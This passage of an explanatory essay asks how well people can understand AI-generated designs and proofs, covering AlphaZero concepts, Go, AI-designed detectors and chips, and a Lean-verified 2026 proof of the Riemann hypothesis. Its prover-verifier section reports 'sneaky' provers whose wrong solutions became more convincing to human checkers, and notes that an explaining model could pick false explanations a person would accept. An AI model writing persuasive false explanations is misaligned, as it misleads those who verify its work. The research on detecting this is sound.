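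But even a builder with a better memory would have reason to build in parts, because interruptions can destroy unfinished work. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Whenever the telephone interrupts them, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Hora builds units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Tempus adds all 1,000 pieces one at a time. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call at each piece, Hora completes a unit on about nine attempts in ten, while Tempus completes a watch on about one attempt in 23,000.

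Testing is also much easier when parts work independently. Suppose a device has 30 parts, with ten possible versions of each. If the parts are independent, 300 tests are enough to find the best version of every part. If every part affects all the others, there are 10³⁰ combinations to test, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion tests a second. A superintelligence would have ways to narrow the search, but independent parts would save it work too.

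Parts that do several jobs can make a better machine. An airliner's wings lift the plane and also hold its fuel. This saves weight, but engineers can't redesign the fuel tanks without considering the wings. A superintelligence could manage many more such connections than a human engineer.

So its inventions would probably have parts, but the parts might be much bigger than ours. An engine might have eight units that a person could draw on one page, but each unit might contain a thousand variables that all affect one another. Given Halford's limit of about four variables, people might understand how the units work together but have to treat each one as a sealed box, checking what it does without following how it works. Whether they could understand the inside of a unit would depend largely on whether a few good definitions could sum it up, as Boolos's did for his table. People could also ask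 for simpler parts and accept a somewhat heavier or less efficient engine.

### A ceiling, a rising cost and a falling share

People could fall behind a superintelligence in three different ways, and the word "plateau" fits only one of them well. With a *hard ceiling*, no one could follow an explanation beyond a certain length. A million-page explanation would be past the ceiling for one person if nobody could shorten it and if understanding any part required understanding the whole. A team might still manage it by dividing up the pages, but only if each member could condense their share into something the others could use.

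With *rising learning time*, people could always learn the next theory, but each would take longer than the last. Boudry and colleagues expect this kind of soft limit. If the first theory took one year to learn and each new one took twice as long as the one before, the first five would take 31 years. The sixth would take another 32, so someone with a 40-year career could finish only five. Better textbooks and ideas could slow the rise, as they have for calculus.

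With a *falling share*, people understand more every year and never reach a limit, but almost everything the superintelligence knows is still new to them. This could happen even if explanations took no more effort to follow than before. Suppose a superintelligence produces one unit of new knowledge in its first year and doubles its output every year, while people absorb one unit a year. After ten years it has produced 1,023 units and people have absorbed 10, just under 1 per cent. After 20 years they have absorbed 20 units out of more than a million.

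Individual scientists can already study only a small share of published research. Researchers publish roughly three million papers a year, and at ten pages each, a whole career of close study would cover about half a per cent of one year's output. Science can still function because somebody has understood each paper, or at least somebody wrote it. There might be no such person for most of a superintelligence's output.

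How much a falling share matters depends on how the units build on one another. If an invention from the tenth year requires just one unit from each earlier year, people could prepare for it in nine years, so they could understand any invention they cared enough about, though not all of them. But if it requires everything that came before, they would have to absorb 511 units first, which would take more than five centuries at one unit a year.

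## What have people learned from machine designs and games?

Nobody can yet test people on a superintelligence's inventions, but researchers have studied how much people learn from programs that are far better than they are at one kind of task. The most direct test used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any human by training only on games against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

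### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, one of which has over 16,000 entries. A search then uses the network to compare possible continuations and picks the best. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on these numbers. They looked for weights that gave each step of the chosen continuation a higher total than the matching step of the rejected ones. If a position had only three numbers, say 5, 2 and 7 in the chosen continuation and 3, 2 and 8 in a rejected one, putting all the weight on the first number would give the chosen one the higher total. Many sets of weights usually work, so the team took the one with the smallest weights overall, which tends to give most of the numbers a weight of zero.

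To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, researchers used positions where two versions of it, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. Even so, many of the candidates were ideas that people already had, or applied to only one position.

To find the useful ones, the team first tried to teach each candidate to another AI, an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions, along with the finished program's moves, and tested it on others. They compared its progress with that of an AI trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

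A second filter checked for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

### Teaching it to grandmasters

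Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried a set of puzzles unaided. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

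| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only later in the main line, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White would be losing after this if the pawn had not moved and left Black's king exposed.

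The grandmasters could follow lines like this one, and their results on new puzzles suggest that they had begun to grasp some of the ideas behind them. But nobody has put those ideas into words very well. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in this puzzle as using small tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, and admit that their description may miss much of it.

The study was very small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other difficult puzzles. The fourth grandmaster's gain could easily be luck. The lessons may also have taught the players only to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think players this experienced do that anyway. The team tested only concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so we can't infer from eight successes out of 13 what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

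### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides a much larger sample. In March 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Within about a year, strong Go programs were available to everyone.

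*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It judged the quality of each move by using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much the move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

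Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. Moves after the 20th had also improved, although by that point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. So the professionals had learned something they could apply to new positions, though the statistics can't show whether they could have explained it.

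Other evidence suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The article also reports that the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained more than older ones.

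A more recent paper, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), found that the effect on openings was small. It analysed over 118,000 games between humans, going back to 1600. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas young Japanese professionals had invented several in the 1930s.

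People still play far worse than the programs. Beheim notes that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. If the rating formula holds across so large a gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. This apparent plateau may have little to do with ideas that people can't grasp. When AlphaGo Zero chose moves with its network alone, without searching ahead, DeepMind rated it at 3,055, well below the best humans. Much of its advantage therefore comes from calculating thousands of continuations for each move, which a player could understand but not do at the board.

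### A zoo of detectors

Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a machine that has to work in the physical world would be a better comparison with a superintelligence's inventions. Physicists have used AI to design some of these machines. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, splits a laser beam and sends it down two arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the recombined light reveals the difference.

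In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to look for better detector layouts. Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that has up to 463 adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so Urania can reach a new layout just by adjusting settings. It also deletes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

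Urania found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO, even after the team tuned Voyager for the same signals. At their best frequencies, the top designs were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive as Voyager.

Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the AI's first designs were "really not comprehensible by people" and showed no symmetry or beauty. The physicists simplified the designs but still took months to work out what one of them was doing. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The team realised that this probably relied on a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

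Krenn and colleagues simplified and explained three of the designs in detail.

- **The general-purpose detector** feeds laser light into the two arms from their far ends, whereas LIGO feeds it in at the corner where they meet. It can therefore use two 36-watt lasers in place of Voyager's single 152-watt one. A long chamber between two mirrors then filters the light, much as in a scheme that theorists had already proposed.
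- **The supernova detector** contains mirrors that weigh only ten grams, light enough for the laser beam to push them. The team reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The comparison showed that the movement makes the signal about a thousand times stronger and adds only a little noise. Physicists already knew that light could act on a mirror like a spring, but this was a new version of the effect.
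- **The neutron-star detector**, which looks for signals from just after two neutron stars merge, was the least intuitive. The team made it simpler on purpose, and this halved its sensitivity.

The physicists grasped these three designs, and for the supernova design they could say what would happen if a part changed. For at least one machine, the neutron-star detector, the version that people can explain is half as good as the one they can't.

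Most of the other designs remain unexplained. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks are "still completely alien" to the researchers, who have published the designs in an online "Detector Zoo" for others to study. The designs may remain unexplained more because of a shortage of time than a limit of the human mind, since each explanation takes months and few people are working on them.

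Nobody has built any of these detectors, so even the ones that physicists can explain have passed only simulated tests, and those tests had gaps. When the simulation checked too few frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were sensitive at exactly the frequencies it checked. The simplified versions also had far too much noise from heat in the mirrors, and the team had to adjust them. People found both problems because they understood the physics well enough to know what else to check.

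### Quicker explanations

Physicists have sometimes understood a strange machine design and then built it. Two photons are *entangled* if they share a single quantum state, so that measuring one tells an experimenter something about the other. In the 1990s Anton Zeilinger and colleagues found a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, starting from two entangled pairs. When Krenn's group asked their software for the best way to do this, it produced a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". The design used an idea from another area of optics, in which several photons interfere with one another. The group confirmed mathematically that it should work, and in 2024 a team in China built it and found that it worked.

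The group has since tried to get explanations along with the designs. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn recalled that understanding earlier solutions often took "days or weeks – if we understood them at all". The group's new language model writes a short Python program that generates a series of experiments, including larger versions of the same task. Researchers can read the code and see which structures repeat.

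This is a form of compression. A design for one experiment may depend on quirks of that case, but a short program that works for every size has to contain something general. A short program doesn't always help people understand the result, and the one that generates chess endgame tables is an example. But the code for an experiment describes how to build it, so the code's structure is more likely to match something a physicist can use.

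### Chips without parts

Engineers have had less success explaining some machine-designed wireless chips. A designer normally combines familiar parts such as antennas and filters. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead starts with what the chip should do and has an AI work backwards to a layout. Princeton University (2025) contrasts this method with the usual "bottom-up approach". According to Live Science, the AI treats the chip as one object rather than a collection of existing elements.

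The resulting metal shapes look random. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The group made several of the chips and confirmed that they worked.

Engineers know the laws that govern these chips. They can calculate the electric and magnetic fields at any point in the metal and predict how the chip will respond to a signal. They can use the chips, check them, and in a sense follow how they work step by step. But they don't know why a chip's shape works better than a similar one, so they can't grasp the design or easily change it by hand. If thousands of small pieces of metal all affect one another, there might be no short explanation, and the best one may be the full calculation.

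A much older circuit used physical effects that its designer had not thought of. In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange, and restricted the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells. The computer tried random arrangements, kept the best ones, and mixed and altered them over thousands of rounds. Thompson gave the chip no clock, which most digital circuits need to keep time.

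The final circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Thompson had tested every arrangement on a real chip, so the process could use small physical differences between cells that simulations of digital circuits ignore.

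Thompson and Paul Layzell later spent a long time analyzing the circuit, which no engineer would have designed. They could explain most of it, including how loops of cells amplified a tiny effect in the silicon into a clean signal. They ruled out several candidates for that effect but never identified it, even though the circuit had only 100 cells, about as few as one could hope for in a problem of this kind.

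### An AI that explains itself

None of these programs could explain its work. A superintelligence presumably could, and language models already explain theirs, although their explanations aren't always easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its written solutions harder for people to check.

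Their remedy resembles the exchange between Merlin and Arthur. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Training rewards a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that it accepts, with the same model playing both roles. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

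The team also gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had been writing for a small AI. This suggests that an AI could learn to explain things to people by practising on a weaker AI. But over the same training, the sneaky solutions became more convincing, and people became less accurate at judging them.

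More recently, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that a language model explain things through conversation, keeping track of what its user knows and adapting its teaching. They hope people could learn superhuman concepts this way. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where a player could try a different move and see how AlphaZero would reply.

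Kim and colleagues accept that this method is less suitable when a model might be deceptive and the stakes are high. The model could use information about a person's beliefs to choose a false explanation that the person would accept. The teaching is also hard to evaluate because the person's questions shape the lesson. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that two people who ask different questions may come away with different explanations of the same system, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

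### True or merely satisfying?

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Most people lowered their ratings after trying to write out how each device worked. A fluent explanation from an AI could easily leave a learner with the same false confidence.

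*Interpreting Agentic Systems* also warns that the reasons a language model gives may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. This is a more serious problem for understanding the model than for understanding an invention, because an explanation can be wrong about how the AI found a design but right about why the design works. For example, the explanation of AlphaZero's bishop move is correct if White really does lose when the pawn stays on its starting square, regardless of how the network chose the move.

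A learner can test an explanation of an invention by using it to predict something new. Someone who understands the supernova detector should be able to predict, before running the simulation, how heavier mirrors would change the signal. The grandmasters' final round of puzzles tested their understanding in this way. The learner or a third party should choose the questions, because a dishonest teacher would pick cases that its explanation gets right.

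People could also practise on explanations they know might be false. A teacher could mix honest explanations with ones from an AI trained to mislead, and tell the learners afterwards which were which. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned in roughly this way and became harder to fool. We don't know whether people would improve as much, because the people in that experiment judged solutions without receiving the training themselves.

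These tests are better at catching false explanations than incomplete ones, such as a lesson on refrigerators that never mentions the ozone layer.

### From AlphaZero to a superintelligence

One reason for optimism is that these programs often arrived at ideas that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the numbers in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Urania's detectors relied on known physics in new combinations. Both results fit Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds tend to reach the same concepts. Another reason for optimism is that neither program was designed to teach people.

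Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging evidence when they examined a different program, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. A neural network processes a position in layers, each working on the results of the one before. In the early layers, the team could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Those layers might still contain the concepts in a form that the test couldn't detect, but the program may also be using something that people have no name for.

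The successes also come from favourable cases. Krenn and colleagues say their method needs a huge number of possible designs, a fast and reliable simulator, and a precise definition of success. The simulator and the definition also make a design much easier to explain, because a physicist can change one part and immediately see the effect. A medicine that acts on the whole body, or a plan for an economy, could not be tested so easily. Everyone who studied AlphaZero's moves also already knew the rules of chess, whereas a superintelligence's invention might depend on several new sciences.

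The speed at which machines produce designs may be a bigger obstacle to understanding them than the strangeness of the designs. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues replaced the slow simulator with a neural network that imitates it. In a few hours, they found better detector designs than the older method had found in five days. Adhikari's team had needed months to understand just one design.

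## Do mathematicians understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Physicists can explain a few of Urania's detectors, but they can't be sure that any of them works until somebody builds one. By contrast, a computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct before anyone understands it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Within a day, mathematicians knew from a computer check that the proof was correct. By the end of the month they had a rough idea of its plan, but nobody had published a complete explanation written for people.

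The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below a million, there are 78,498 primes, and the formula gives about 78,628. Under the hypothesis, this error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number. For the primes below a trillion, that means an error of at most about 1.1 million in a count of nearly 38 billion.

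Bernhard Riemann's 1859 version of the hypothesis is about the *zeta function*, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has two parts, an ordinary "real" number and a multiple of the square root of −1. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's summary, the hypothesis is that all the "non-obvious" zeros, the places where the function equals zero, have a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros determine the errors in the formula for primes. Alpöge's proof also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a family of related functions. Those functions help mathematicians count primes of particular kinds, such as those ending in 7.

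### A proof written for a computer

According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. The code is a formal proof in the programming language Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

A textbook can prove in one line that two odd numbers add up to an even one. The numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1). In Lean, the writer must define "odd" and "even" and then justify each rearrangement by a rule or an earlier theorem, though the software can fill in many routine steps. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step does not follow, whether a careful professor or an unreliable AI wrote it.

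The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so a valid proof of a badly worded statement might have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. This statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain these tools, certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two programs had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

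*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate verification at the University of Waterloo. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on and found no errors. The results used only Lean's three standard axioms.

One critic, J. L. Nielsen, objected that some conditions in the archive are trivially true, so theorems about them have no content. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) addresses this objection. A trivially true condition might make part of the archive pointless, but it couldn't make the kernel accept a false conclusion, because the final theorem uses Mathlib's own definitions and the kernel checks that every step leading to it follows.

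Alpöge could have released a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument, and he thought it would be wrong to post a huge document that nobody could read. In his note, he put the draft at over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he admitted a few days later that this figure was a joke. He had padded the draft for fun, and its real length was about 60,000 pages.

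Reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years of 2,000 hours each. Cutts (2026) assumed a faster pace in *AI is turning math into a science* and got more than 13 years. Reading the prose draft at two pages an hour would take 15 years. Either would take up much of a career, and someone who finished might remember little of the beginning.

The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are, though. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and specialists understand his proof well and teach it to graduate students. It fills about 130 journal pages, counting a companion paper, and relies on a great deal of earlier work. Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote a complete formal proof of the same theorem in 11 days, and that it came to 13 million lines. That is nearly as long as Alpöge's proof in Lean.

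### The four-colour theorem and a 200-terabyte proof

Mathematicians first argued about proofs that nobody could read after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. They started by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few countries as possible. Such a map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours weren't using.

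Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 other, more complicated arrangements of countries that can't appear in such a map for a similar reason. They also showed that every map of the relevant kind must contain at least one. A smallest map that needs five colours would therefore contain an arrangement it can't contain, so no such map exists. Anyone can grasp this plan, but a computer needed over 1,000 hours to check the arrangements, and no person has ever checked them all by hand.

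In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He held that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. People couldn't survey the computer's part of this proof. They believed it because they trusted the machine and its program, so their evidence was partly experimental, like a physicist's instrument reading.

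Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, the computer only gave mathematicians another way to find out. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem. A second team cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. Both proofs made the result more certain, but there are still far too many cases for anyone to keep in mind.

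Appel and Haken understood the plan of their four color proof because they had devised it, and they used the computer only for the part that was too long for them to do themselves. Claude supplied much of the plan for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Tymoczko had worried that no one could survey the details of the four color proof, but for a while in November 2026 this was true of most of the Riemann argument.

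A proof from 2016 is far longer than Alpöge's and contains almost nothing to understand. In a *Pythagorean triple*, such as 3, 4 and 5, the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could say whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. At Cutts's reading speed of 1,000 characters a minute, one person would need about 1.7 million working years to read it.

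People know exactly how this proof works. The computer divided the possible colourings into cases and ruled out each one, much as a computer could rule out every arrangement of dominoes on the damaged chessboard. But the proof contains no insight like the remark about black and white squares to explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at another number.

### Other AI proofs of 2026

People have digested some of the year's AI proofs very quickly. *Proof digestion* means turning a correct proof into one that people can read, teach and build on. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős had an arrangement that gave somewhat more, and he conjectured that for large n the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved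 this conjecture in May 2026.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that the model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems didn't normally use. The mathematician Will Sawin has since found a better proof, so within months at least one person understood the idea well enough to extend it, which is the highest grade of understanding. No one, including Sawin, had found the counterexample in 80 years of trying.

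In July Claude disproved the *Jacobian conjecture* in three or more dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a set of polynomial formulas changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, then other polynomials can undo it. A counterexample is a specific set of formulas that people can check with routine algebra, so they can follow every step of the refutation even if they have no idea how anyone would have thought of the formulas.

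The closest comparison is the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that an OpenAI model proved in October. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real parts between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that these real parts are all exactly ½, while OpenAI's model proved only that none exceed ⅞. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, compared with roughly 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Within two weeks of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof. Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists who studied it, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

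The experts had an advantage because the model relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed themselves. Others soon built on the result. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a new proof using a number system that includes the square root of −1. Its author had the idea, an AI model wrote a first version, and the author improved it.

Quanta contrasted this with other recent AI proofs, which human experts had not worked through. The best known was OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force pushes it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives its length as about 230,000 lines of Lean. Some mathematicians questioned whether the formal statement matched the intended problem, which a proof-checking kernel cannot determine.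 On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof of about 600,000 lines of Lean for a fluid with no outside force. Specialists were still studying the first proof, which had been public for ten weeks.

These cases suggest that people understand an AI proof quickly when it is short, comes with a readable text and uses methods that some group of specialists already knows. Alpöge's proof was long and had no readable text. Specialists already knew its methods, but no single group knew all of them.

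### Does a proof have to be understood?

Some critics deny that 17 million lines of Lean amount to a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede also think proof is special because anyone can, in principle, check it alone without taking another person's word for it.

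Someone with a large enough computer can check the Lean proof without relying much on other people. They can run the existing checkers, or write another if they don't trust those. A mathematician who cites a long proof from a different field usually relies on others much more. But when the Lean proof appeared, it passed on very few ideas. A year earlier, Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician whom Cutts quotes, had said of a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists."

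Ellenberg's attitude makes particular sense for this theorem. Mathematicians had believed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so confirmation alone told them little. They wanted a proof mainly because they thought it would require new ideas. By contrast, if a machine had found an unexpected error in the design of a bridge, knowing that the error existed would have been valuable in itself.

But knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful even without understanding why. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that number theorists have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these are now theorems. Other results assumed the generalised version, such as those in *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which is about writing whole numbers as sums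 of powers of primes. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a test for primes that was sure to be right only if the generalised hypothesis held. A later form of the test settles any 100-digit number with at most about 106,000 quick calculations. Anyone can now rely on it without reading Alpöge's proof, although other tests never needed the assumption.

Mathematicians have also started to use AI proofs directly in their own work. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) studies number systems in which a number may factor in more than one way. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A system's *class number* measures how badly unique factoring fails. The paper depends on a result by an OpenAI model, and its author chose to work from the formal proof instead of the model's written explanation. Parts of OpenAI's Lean code went into the new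 proof unchanged.

Because Alpöge's proof is certified, people also know that it is correct and therefore worth trying to understand. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a rival proof of over 900 pages, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, but it was wrong. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found that 293 of its statements were false as printed and that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. A student who had spent years on Masullo's text might have understood much of it without learning why the hypothesis is true.

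Much of the disagreement is over the word "proof", and both sides can accept that Alpöge's theorem is certain and that it came without an explanation. They disagree more seriously about whether mathematicians should care more about certainty or explanation. In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. He most values the last stage, which he calls *canonicalization*, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". His *Math 2.0* (October 2026) describes a future in which AI tools help sustain mathematical understanding instead of mostly solving open problems.

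Digesting a proof takes years of skilled work, but mathematicians have traditionally earned jobs and prizes by proving new theorems. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) therefore proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as universities have for a new proof. Without a change like this, much of what AI proves could remain unexplained simply because explaining it would not help anyone's career.

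### What people know about the argument

The main idea of Alpöge's proof comes from an easier problem. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials, where it limits how many solutions certain equations can have. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an unusually simple way to prove such limits. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If every solution of an equation is a root of that polynomial, the equation has at most 100 solutions, and if every solution is a root repeated ten times, it has at most ten. Stepanov constructed polynomials in which the solutions were roots repeated many times, which gave a limit close to the true number.

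A root of a polynomial is repeated if the slope of its graph is also zero there. A whole number has no slope, so it was hard to see what could replace repetition in a proof about ordinary primes, and Alpöge set out to find a substitute. The proof he found with Claude uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift partly substitutes for a repeated root. For the primes up to a number X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million, a length that amazed Alpöge.

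A number theorist who knows this much can say what the proof imitates, but not why such a long chain is possible or why it is strong enough. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, told *The Register* in a 24 November article, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines written to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein's group confirmed the next day that the compact version proved the same five theorems. The readable version, which took five days to find, is 58 times shorter than the original. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, instead of 24 years. Nobody knows yet how much shorter the proof will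 get, but Alpöge expects short arguments to follow.

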